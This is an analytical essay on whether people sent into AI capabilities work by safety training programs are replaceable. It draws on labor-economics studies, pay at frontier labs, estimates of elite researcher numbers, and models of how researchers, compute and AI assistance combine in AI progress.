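*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examines what happens when firms lose existing workers, rather than the potential hires studied in the visa lotteries. The researchers used German social security records to find about 34,000 full-time workers under 65 who died between 1980 and 2008 without a hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. All worked at firms that had 3 to 30 full-time staff four years before the death. The researchers matched each of them to a living worker of the same age, sex and education level, with similar pay, at a firm of the same size, and compared what happened to the two firms.

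At the first yearly count after a death, the firm had 0.34 fewer workers than its match. A year later the gap was 0.12, and after that it was too small to distinguish from zero. So the firms replaced people, but took a year or two. In the first year they paid the remaining coworkers about €187 more each, or 0.66%, and those coworkers were slightly more likely to stay. Over five years the extra pay for all of a dead worker's colleagues came to €4,241, about 13% of that worker's annual salary.

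If replacing someone were quick and cheap, the firm would have no reason to pay the others more. Jäger and colleagues use the raise to work out how expensive hiring must be. Let w_I be what current staff earn, w_m the going rate for a new hire, and c′ the cost of recruiting and training one more person. Let η measure how strongly staff respond to being paid above the going rate. The firm can keep one more person by raising pay, but the raise also goes to everyone who would have stayed anyway, so the full cost is w_I + (w_I − w_m)/η. Hiring one more person costs w_m + c′. The firm does best when these are equal, which gives

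$$w_I - w_m = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,c'.$$

They estimate η at 0.3 to 0.4, so hiring costs are roughly four times the pay premium. They put the cost of replacing a worker at 65% to 278% of a year's salary. The low end allows for the possibility that coworkers earned more because they worked longer hours. Employer surveys usually put hiring and training costs at about a month's pay, though they may leave out the time a newcomer takes to become as useful as the person who left.

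The exact figures depend heavily on the model. Under a different assumption about how customers respond to prices, the replacement cost was 440% of salary, but that version of the model also required a going rate of minus €63,000 a year. The evidence for the pay rises is much stronger.

The most relevant question for AI is whether specialists are harder to replace. Jäger and Heining (2022) wrote that replacement costs are "larger in thin markets and when skills are specialized". In a thin market, few people nearby do the same kind of work. The June 2024 version's abstract still mentions thin markets, but it no longer includes the separate claim about specialized skills or the claim that coworkers in other occupations lose pay when a specialist dies.

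The evidence for both is weak. In the model, replacement costs are about twice as high in thin markets as in thick ones. But the underlying raises for coworkers in the same occupation were €187 and €122, each with a standard error of around €100, so the difference could easily be due to chance. After the death of a highly educated worker, coworkers' pay changed by −€84, with a standard error of €182. Even a clear fall in pay wouldn't show that such workers are easy to replace, because their coworkers may have been less productive without them.

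The raises were, if anything, larger where unemployment was high, though the evidence for this is weak. If more job seekers made replacement easier, the raises should have been smaller there. Jäger and colleagues note that the result fits models in which a bigger pool of applicants makes a good match more expensive to find.

Most of the workers who died had trained as apprentices, and their firms had about 14 employees, so the percentages won't carry over to a lab. Money also matters less to a lab, which could spend 278% of an engineer's $500,000 pay, about $1.4 million, on replacing her without slowing its research. The difference between losing an employee and failing to hire one probably does carry over. An engineer who quits after three years takes with her knowledge that no applicant has, so her departure should set the lab back more than if she had turned down the job.

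### Star scientists and Soviet mathematicians

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell more for those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt their output more than losing the scientist's connections.

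At a lab, this would make the quality gap larger than comparing two people's own work suggests. A leading researcher who makes twenty colleagues 5% more productive adds the output of one more colleague, which a runner-up with equal technical skill might not do. But we can't infer from the study how much science as a whole lost, because researchers outside the star's circle may have taken up the same problems. Also, few graduates of a training program will be stars of this kind.

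All the studies so far follow particular companies or collaborators, so they miss what displaced workers do elsewhere in the market. Doran and colleagues acknowledge that total employment and patenting could rise if those workers find jobs at other firms.

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied a whole field. After 1992 many Soviet mathematicians emigrated, a good number to the United States, where university posts and space in leading journals were limited. American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' published less and wrote fewer outstanding papers. Some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

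This is the strongest support for the substitution claim in any of these studies, because the displacement happened across a profession and the newcomers were very good. The net addition share was close to zero, and the people displaced were nearly as productive as those who replaced them. But the displacement depended on the number of posts staying roughly fixed. An AI lab that can raise money to hire more researchers does not face the same limit as a mathematics department.

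The damage was also concentrated in the subjects the Soviets knew best. If engineers from safety programs mostly apply for the same few kinds of lab job, they may displace each other while jobs that need other skills stay open.

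## How few people drive frontier AI progress, and can they be replaced?

Averages over thousands of ordinary hires may be a poor guide to jobs that only a handful of people can do well. A member of the Lightcone team, which runs the forum LessWrong, made this objection in a comment on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Some people who worry about AI do capabilities work anyway because they assume an equally able and less worried researcher would otherwise do it. The commenter called this "badly mistaken" because few people really push the frontier forward, and for jobs at that level the first choice is often much better than the second.

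If that is right, the substitution claim fails where it matters most. Suppose a lab has a fixed number of jobs, and its first choice for one job produces twice as much as the runner-up. Half of her output is then additional, even though the lab would have filled the job without her. However, the comment gives no figures, and it addresses people who already do this kind of work, whose situation differs from that of someone finishing a training program.

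A long queue of applicants doesn't have to narrow the gap. Suppose researchers' output follows a power law, so that the chance of someone producing more than x falls in proportion to x^−α. Then the ratio R between the best applicant's output and the second-best's obeys

$$P(R > t) = t^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } t \ge 1.$$

The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. Half the time, the best applicant beats the next one by at least 41% if α is 2, and by at least 100% if α is 1. Ten times as many applicants would give the lab better first and second choices but wouldn't change the ratio between them. Under a bell curve, where extreme values are much rarer, the gap shrinks as the number of applicants grows. Which distribution better describes AI research is an open question, but the real gap is smaller than either one implies because labs can't reliably identify the best applicant.

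### Estimates of the elite's size

Published estimates of how many people matter at the frontier range from a few dozen to tens of millions. The low estimates come from the press and from people who hire researchers. They appear in Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist; *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (The Verge, 2024), an interview with Naveen Rao, who ran AI at the software company Databricks; a 2025 Reuters report; and Mealha's 2026 Euronews article, *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*. Sam Altman gave a much higher number in a television interview that Ma (2025) covered in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the widest range. It considers whom governments would have to watch if they agreed to halt such research.

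| Source | Estimate | Who is counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | About 100 | People who know how to make a state-of-the-art model | One unnamed technologist's remark |
| Reuters | A few dozen to around 1,000 | Researchers with outsized contributions to language models | Eight unnamed sources |
| Mealha | A few hundred | People who can build frontier systems at scale | None given |
| The Verge | Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | The interviewer's figure, which Rao accepted |
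| Scher | Thousands to tens of millions, with tens of thousands as the overall guess | From technical staff at frontier companies to all software engineers and AI chip company staff | Rough estimates from an earlier paper |
| Ma | Tens or hundreds of thousands | People capable of research toward superintelligence | Altman's guess |

These figures are all impressions, except perhaps the bottom of Scher's range, which anyone with access to the companies' payrolls could check. The venture capitalist who relayed the figure of 100 added that the number had grown since. Rao answered only "Yeah" on the number. The people who gave the low figures may also have been repeating one another, since they work in a small industry and read the same articles.

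Official statistics don't help much. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) judged that demand for AI workers was growing faster than the supply from American universities, but cautioned that its assessment of demand was limited. It also covered AI workers in general, and a shortage of them could exist whether the group driving frontier progress is small or large.

The low and high figures conflict less than they appear to, because Rao was talking about people who can build a frontier model today and Altman about people who could do such work if somebody found them. There could be 1,000 of the first and 100,000 of the second, in which case 99 out of every 100 capable people haven't had the chance or the training. Scher was estimating how many people an inspector would need to list to avoid missing anyone dangerous, and that list would include many people who would never advance the frontier.

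Altman also had a motive to describe the talent pool as large, because rivals were offering his staff enormous sums at the time. He said they were chasing "a few shiny names". But in late 2023, according to Reuters, he had written admiringly of "10,000x engineer/researchers", meaning people 10,000 times as effective as the average. Both remarks could be true if many people can do the job but very few do it brilliantly. In that case, the large pool he described is no evidence that the brilliant ones are replaceable.

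The small size of the elite doesn't prove that its members are irreplaceable. If five hundred people were about equally good, they could replace one another as long as some were available. The Brookings essay emphasizes how scarce AI talent is, but concedes that when staff resign because they can't change their company's direction, others take their place. The objection requires a lab's first choice to be much better than the next candidate, and the size of the elite doesn't show whether that is the case.

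### What top pay is evidence of

The labs' spending is better evidence, because a company that overrates a researcher loses money. In 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged $542,000 in salary and equity, so the DeepMind offers were about 37 times as high. OpenAI also offered a few researchers $2 million bonuses, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to stay instead of joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Some had to stay only a year to collect the whole bonus.

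The most famous pay figures are less reliable. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was describing a competitor's offers. He boasted that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, but The Ringer (2025) notes that enough staff left for an OpenAI executive to compare the experience to a home invasion. Ma mentions one offer that reportedly exceeded $1 billion. Meta hired Alexandr Wang to lead its superintelligence team when it invested $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI. Mealha puts his equity at $100 million to $150 million over five years, but the source is an alleged leak. Mealha also warns that some of the pay figures circulating are disputed.

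Even the smaller sums suggest that the people receiving them are hard to replace. A lab would be unlikely to pay $20 million if it could get nearly the same work for $542,000, so the people who set pay must believe that the next available candidate would be much worse for the company.

A replacement who is "much worse for the company" may be only slightly worse at research. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing power. One researcher's ideas would make that computing 5% more productive, and the runner-up's would make it 4% more productive. The runner-up is only a fifth less useful, but the difference is worth $100 million a year. Rao gave a similar example about a programmer he had once employed, who had since moved to OpenAI. The man's code runs every time one of OpenAI's models produces an answer, and Rao imagined someone calculating the savings at $4 billion. To judge whether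 the man was replaceable, we would need to know how much the next-best programmer would have saved.

Labs also pay researchers partly for an advantage over other labs. If a researcher let her lab release an improvement three months before a rival that was about to have the same idea, and the lab won $50 million worth of customers as a result, she would be worth up to $50 million to her employer, but her effect on the overall pace of AI would be to bring one improvement forward by three months. The bonuses that kept people away from Safe Superintelligence may have been paid partly for this reason, since it can be profitable to keep a researcher just so that a competitor doesn't have her.

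A researcher from a rival lab also brings knowledge of the rival's methods. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire technical know-how by recruiting engineers from companies that already have it. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Hiring someone for a method that a rival already uses mostly helps a lab catch up. It may also speed up the frontier a little, because more people can then build on the method. Someone who has just finished a training program has no knowledge of rivals' methods, so the pay of researchers who do is a poor guide to what she would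 add.

Pay can also understate a researcher's value to a lab. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's advances in mathematical and scientific reasoning, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer was not his best financially. He took it because the company would commit people and computing power to the work he cared about. If many leading researchers choose jobs this way, labs can hire them for less than they are worth.

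### When stars change labs

If elite researchers mattered as much as their pay suggests, labs that lost several of them should fall behind. Labs have lost enough leading people to check this. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited 20 of its employees before she announced her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that three members of that company's founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Axios later counted Lilian Weng as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and she was reportedly also rejoining OpenAI. Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. In 2024, when Google had just rehired Shazeer, Rao used him as an example of someone whose equal would be hard to find.

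Google is the most interesting case because it lost so many people in a short time. In *Seven reasons I wouldn’t count Google out*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, adds Jeff Dean and David Silver to the list and notes that Google's latest model was delayed and morale was poor. The delay could support the objection, but people may have left because the company was already struggling. Marcus thought it a mistake to write Google off, partly because it still has an enormous amount of data from search and email.

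Even a clear slowdown at Google wouldn't show that AI progress had slowed overall, because the people Google lost joined OpenAI and Anthropic. The moves also don't show that stars are replaceable. Axios describes all the labs as recruiting from the same small pool, so when one lab replaces a star, another lab loses one.

Constant poaching may slow the work down. Axios points out that research programs depend on trust and stable teams, and that frequent departures interrupt projects. A researcher's value can also depend on her colleagues' skills. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a security start-up, told Reuters that labs recruit as if assembling chess pieces, asking whether they have enough rooks and knights. A lab that lacks one skill gains little from another excellent researcher with a skill it already has. The second choice for a specialised job may therefore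 be much weaker than the first, even in a field full of talented people.

### Rare ability or rare experience

How replaceable these researchers are depends on how they became so good. At one extreme, the skill comes from running very large experiments, which only a few companies can afford, and almost any strong engineer would acquire it after a few years in the right job. At the other extreme, the skill is a rare talent that people have before they take the job, though it only becomes visible once they are doing the work.

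In the first extreme case, two applicants would start out producing 1 and 0.95, and three years at a lab make anyone ten times as productive. The lab hires the first applicant, who then produces 10 after three years. The runner-up would have produced 9.5 in the same job, so if the number of jobs is fixed, she adds only 0.5, or 5% of her output. She still appears irreplaceable, and rivals start offering her millions, because hardly anybody outside the labs is close to as productive.

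If she resigns at that point, however, the runner-up has spent the three years elsewhere and still produces about 1. Unless the lab can poach an experienced person, it loses nine tenths of what she was producing, at least until a successor has learned the job. So the Lightcone comment could be right about people who already work at the frontier even if the substitution defense is right about people deciding whether to start. An engineer who took a job because someone else would have done it just as well also can't keep giving that reason after the job has made her exceptional.

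At the other extreme, the two applicants start with outputs of 1 and 0.3, and experience raises these to 10 and 3. From her first day, 70% of the first applicant's output is beyond what the second would have produced. A training program that brought her into AI from another field would have made a large difference.

Some evidence suggests that experience matters. The Brookings essay describes staff who manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, a skill nobody can practise at home or in most universities. The essay also says that the number of people able to build a state-of-the-art model grew as open models spread, which suggests that people can learn to do it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI for only two to four years when they left, and they went on to build one of its strongest competitors. Several had been accomplished researchers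 before they joined OpenAI, however, so a few years at a lab may be enough only for people who are already strong researchers.

Leading labs also hire people who have never trained a large model, which suggests that they look for ability and expect new hires to gain the experience on the job. Reuters reported that Anthropic had been recruiting theoretical physicists. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that his team included "extraordinarily talented mathematicians" who would not have come into AI without its recent progress. These examples fit Altman's view that many capable people still work outside the field, but they also suggest that the labs don't think just anyone can learn the work.

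Rao thought the answer differed by job. He saw a growing supply of people who can build and run the infrastructure for large models, but he compared finding a top researcher to finding another LeBron James. If he is right, the substitution claim is more likely to hold for the engineering jobs that many bootcamp graduates would apply for than for the research jobs that the objection is about.

People can develop some of the relevant skill outside the labs. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips, an amount a university group could obtain. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and it is hard to learn which ideas will still work at scale without having seen large experiments.

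The early careers of famous figures can't settle this question. Of the five people Mealha profiles, Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy came up through research, Murati had been a product manager at Tesla, Wang founded a data-labelling company, and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind. All five had both ability and opportunity. A list of successes leaves out equally talented people who never worked at a lab and people who spent five years at one without standing out.

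DeepMind's history suggests that AI progress depends on how researchers work together as well as on their ability. In an early 2023 interview quoted in *Google*, a newsletter article about the company's AI strategy, a former DeepMind researcher said that the lab had mainly recruited elite academics, who preferred projects for two or three people because they needed to be first or last author on papers. The article gives this culture as one reason why Google took so long to catch up with OpenAI, even though it had very able researchers and ample funding.

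A better test would follow applicants a lab barely accepted and those it barely rejected. If the rejected applicants who joined another lab a year later eventually did as well, experience would explain most of the gap, at least among people near the hiring bar. The labs have the records for this comparison, though the results would apply less to the few people at the very top.

### When one trainee outweighs the rest

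For a training program, what matters is the total effect of everyone it sends into capabilities work, and one exceptional person can dominate that total. Suppose that 100 trainees take capabilities jobs. Ninety-nine of them each produce 1, and the other produces 100. Together they produce 199, so this one person has roughly doubled the group's output. In general, if a fraction f of the group produces k times as much as the others, the average is

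$$1 + f(k-1)$$

times what an ordinary member produces.

Differences in replaceability make the imbalance worse. Suppose that only a tenth of an ordinary trainee's output is a real addition, because the lab would have hired someone almost as good, but half of the exceptional trainee's output is. The ninety-nine ordinary trainees together add 9.9 units, and the exceptional one adds 50. The defense that 99% of the trainees were 90% replaceable would be true, but it would leave out more than four fifths of the effect.

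The result is very sensitive to f and k, which are hard to measure. If only one trainee in 1,000 is exceptional, and she is worth 100 ordinary ones, she raises the average by about 10%. If she is worth 10,000, as in Altman's quip, she raises it to about 11 times what it would otherwise be. Anyone who considers the elite objection decisive or trivial is therefore guessing at f and k.

A program's own record may not reveal the problem. If one in 100 people is exceptional and a program has sent 20 people into capabilities work, there is an 82% chance that none of them is exceptional. The organizers would look at 20 unremarkable careers and reasonably conclude that the program had done little harm, although the expected harm was twice what those careers suggest. A survey of typical alumni would underestimate the harm in the same way.

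Selective programs are more exposed to this than open courses. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is exceptional and a fellowship admits 5% of applicants. If it admits half of the exceptional ones, they make up one in 100 of its fellows, ten times their share of applicants. The academic backgrounds Kidd listed suggest that MATS draws on much the same pool as the labs, but they don't show that one in 100 of its scholars, or even one in 1,000, belongs to the elite Rao had in mind.

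Two things could weaken the argument even for a very selective program. First, exceptional trainees can probably get any safety job they want, so those who end up in capabilities work may be weaker than the program's average. They may also be stronger, because the labs make their most tempting offers to the best people. Second, the labs might have found the exceptional trainees without the program. Reuters mentions a firm, Zeki Data, that uses statistical methods from sports scouting to identify promising but unnoticed AI researchers. If recruiters are that thorough, the program is less often the reason an exceptional person enters the field, whether she then works on safety or capabilities. But Neel Nanda's turn away from finance shows that at least some very able people enter the field through the safety community.

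Some of the few people who drive frontier AI progress are also concerned about safety. Anthropic's founders included some of the people most responsible for OpenAI's early GPT models, and several former OpenAI staff have said they started new companies to build AI with different values on safety. No safety training program produced this group, but a program that selects for both concern about safety and exceptional technical ability is looking for similar people.

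## How much does one more researcher speed up AI progress?

A researcher's effect on AI progress depends on her ability and her resources, above all computing power. Economists describe how researchers and computing power combine with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of its inputs. We can use it to estimate how much progress extra researchers add, and so roughly test the size claim, that one more person in a large workforce is negligible.

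### Researchers and computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a lab that uses researchers, L, and computing power set aside for research, K, to find better algorithms. The quality of its algorithms, A, improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

Here θ is a scaling constant, and φ is below 1 if each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since two teams chasing the same idea achieve less than two teams chasing different ones. F is research effort:

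$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The weight γ reflects the importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a lab raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller or better-chosen experiments. If σ is 0, the lab needs researchers and computing power in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, where a second driver doesn't help a bus carry more passengers.

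To see what one more researcher adds, we need the labor elasticity, e_L, which is the percentage by which F grows when a lab has 1% more researchers and the same chips:

$$e_L = \frac{(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}}{\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose e_L is 0.8 and the lab then increases its number of researchers tenfold without buying more chips. If σ is 0.5, e_L falls to 0.29, so further hires add much less than before. If σ is 2.58, e_L rises to 0.94.

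When σ is low, a new researcher may spend much of her time waiting. If a lab's chips can run 1,000 experiments a week and its researchers already propose 3,000 worthwhile ones, her experiment can run only in place of another. She then adds only the difference in value between the two. So she can displace a colleague's work even when the lab has created a new job for her.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

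Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the ratio of wages to computing prices with the amount of computing per employee. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs used far more of it per person. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means people and computing power are strong substitutes.

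The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. It replaces K with the number of these experiments a lab can run, which depends on the lab's research computing divided by the computing needed to train a frontier model. Cheaper chips don't necessarily make these experiments cheaper. If the price of an hour of computing halves but a frontier-sized run takes ten times as many hours, each experiment costs five times as much. This model's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case of buses and drivers.

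Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. They think the first has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did so completely. The first model's estimate of σ also varies with the data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the original, but 0.89 is below 1, which means computing power eventually limits what extra staff can do.

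Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the limits of their data. Their headcounts include product and operations staff. For most years outside DeepMind, they pieced wages together from job postings, salary websites and news reports, and they partly guessed which chips each company was using. The weakest figures are for research computing. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

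*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that points in the opposite direction, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but nine to one is far from one to three. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same everywhere, because it would multiply all the figures by the same factor. But it would be a serious problem if the ratio changed over time, especially for the second model, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

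Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like labs to run experiments that give teams random amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Where the figure of 0.8 comes from

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give a much more definite answer. They use the special case in which σ is 1:

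$$Y = A K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}.$$

Here A is general productivity, and the labor elasticity is 1 − γ regardless of the number of researchers. They measure output, Y, by AI papers and patents, chess program ratings, scores on standard language and image tests, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. L is the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists employed in the United States. K is the country's stock of computing power, which they calculated from investment in computers, the price of computation and depreciation.

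Douglas and Verstyuk set γ, the elasticity of output with respect to computing power, at 0.2, which makes the labor elasticity 0.8. With this value, computing power that doubles every two years would by itself double output every ten years, which is about how fast the numbers of papers and patents grew. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and 66% to 79% in the other measures. But performance on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers. They suspect that AI's share of all computing has grown, which their data don't capture.

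The labor elasticity of 0.8 is the share of value added that American companies in scientific research and development services paid to their employees in 2017. Douglas and Verstyuk did not estimate it from what happened when AI labs hired more researchers. An industry's payroll share equals its labor elasticity if doubling both inputs doubles output and each input earns what it contributes, and they assume both. They cite as a point in the model's favor that they took 0.8 from a separate source instead of choosing the value that fitted best. This does make the fit more impressive, but many things have grown exponentially since the 1970s, and a formula with the wrong labor elasticity could also produce a rising curve.

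Frontier labs also divide their spending differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They show that a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. By that reasoning, the labor elasticity at a frontier lab is closer to a third than to 0.8, although the estimate covers only the cost of training particular models, not a lab's whole research budget.

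Both figures count all researchers equally. Douglas and Verstyuk know that people differ in productivity, but they use the number of researchers and include the differences in a constant, because the pay premium in these occupations has been steady since 1970. That is reasonable for a whole profession, whose mix of talent stays about the same, but less so for ten particular people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding researchers up in this way because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

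### Ten more researchers among five thousand

An illustrative example shows what these elasticities mean. Suppose training programs add ten researchers to a group of labs that employ 5,000, after subtracting everyone the ten displace. That is 0.2% more researchers. With a labor elasticity of 0.8, the labs' output rises by

$$0.8 \times 0.2\% = 0.16\%,$$

and 0.16% of a year is a little over half a day. So each year the labs make about half a day's more progress than they otherwise would have.

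The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| The ten researchers | Labor elasticity | Extra output | Extra progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.16% | 14 hours |
| Average | One third | 0.07% | 6 hours |
| Average, with every experiment waiting for chips | 0 | 0 | None |
| Each worth 10 average researchers | 0.8 | 1.6% | 6 days |
| Each worth 100 average researchers | 0.8 | 16% | 57 days |

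If duplicated work is common, all of these are too high. With a λ of 0.5, they would roughly halve.

The rows for exceptional researchers assume that there are enough chips for their extra work, but a shortage of chips can make good judgment more valuable. In a lab limited entirely by its chips, an ordinary new researcher adds nothing. A researcher who chooses experiments well enough to make everything the lab runs 1% more informative still adds about 1% to its progress, or three and a half days a year.

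The half-day gains also don't add up from year to year. Cunningham and colleagues assume, for a rough calculation, that research effort at the labs triples every year. At that rate, the labs would have had 0.16% more effort about half a day later anyway. If ideas get harder to find, so that steady progress requires ever more effort, a lasting 0.16% increase eventually puts AI about half a day ahead of schedule and keeps it there. This holds even if the programs keep sending enough people to remain 0.2% of a growing workforce.

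A lab can also replace an engineer by spending the money on chips instead. If the lab divides its budget well, the last $500,000 it spends on staff produces as much progress as the last $500,000 it spends on chips. Hiring an engineer who costs $500,000 a year instead of buying chips then changes very little, unless she is worth more than her pay. This argument is strongest for a lab with a fixed budget and weaker for one that can raise more money to hire her or can't get chips at a reasonable price.

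### When AI does the engineering

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to AI research before 2025, which is no longer a safe assumption, according to the labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, claims that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also says, according to Scientific American, that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding.

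All of these figures are self-reported, and the companies have reasons to publish impressive ones. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released its figures. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic staff estimated in surveys that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues, who collected the surveys, consider this very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study of experienced programmers found that AI tools made them less productive, but it tested tools from early 2025.

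Speeding up one part of a job also leaves the other parts to limit how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose an engineer spends 60% of her time writing code and 40% on other tasks, and AI makes her coding eight times faster. A job that took 100 hours now takes 47.5, so she works only about twice as fast overall, and the other tasks take up 84% of her time. The Decoder reported that something like this had already happened at Anthropic, where human code review had become the bottleneck.

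Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI could already keep speeding up its own development without more people or chips. They measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. By their rough calculation, each additional point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If that made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the gain was 9% per point:

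$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09.$$

Even on a generous reading, the labs' progress depended on adding people or chips. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to grow, because newer models help with research more than older ones did.

### Engineers and the people who direct them

Whether AI makes an extra human more or less valuable depends on which tasks still need one. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of them, and only humans can do the rest. Let h be the share of tasks that only humans can do, L the amount of human labor and X the amount of AI labor, measured in researcher-equivalents. If AI labor is plentiful, the humans all work on the human-only tasks, and research effort can't exceed

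$$\frac{L}{h^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

In this formula, σ measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli's main estimates use 0.61. If half the tasks are human-only, the ceiling is 5.9 times what the humans could do alone. At that ceiling, each additional person adds 5.9 times as much as they would have without AI, and the ten extra researchers raise output by the full 0.2%, equivalent to about 18 hours of progress a year.

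Now suppose AI can do at least nine tenths of the tasks, but the lab has only enough chips to run AI systems equivalent to nine times its human staff. Humans then also work on tasks that AI could do, and research effort is L + X, or 10 times L. Each human adds as much as she would have without AI, but the total is ten times larger, so the ten researchers raise output by 0.02%, or less than two hours of extra progress a year. The lab could get the same work by running a few more copies of its model.

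Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so a shortage of computing power would reduce both figures. It also treats all humans as equally good at every task. In practice, an engineer might mostly implement other people's ideas, while a researcher decides which ideas to test.

Engineers who implement ideas are becoming easier to replace. If one turns down a job, an AI system may do much of the work instead, and a lab can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. The claim that the work would get done without her is probably stronger than it was in 2023, and it no longer depends on a long queue of applicants. It isn't a complete defense of taking the job, because someone has to check what the AI writes. If review is the bottleneck, a careful engineer who reviews well may still speed up her lab.

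A researcher who chooses what to test may gain influence, because AI systems as well as colleagues carry out her decisions. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, summarized by The Decoder, people keep control of the direction of research and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. One person would then be 1% of the staff, and a bad choice of direction could waste work equivalent to that of thousands of people. The claim that one person's effect is small would be much harder to defend for her than for one engineer among 5,000.

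But people may not keep that role for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers, in which Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models released in 2025. If this trend continues, good research judgment could be only a temporary advantage. Still, making better decisions in a company's test doesn't prove that a model could set a whole lab's agenda.

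Better data could show which human jobs are still hard to automate. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far each one is automated, but it published only the overall shares. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for staff numbers by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer). With those numbers and the rating for each category, an outsider could check whether labs are cutting back on the work that new bootcamp graduates usually do.

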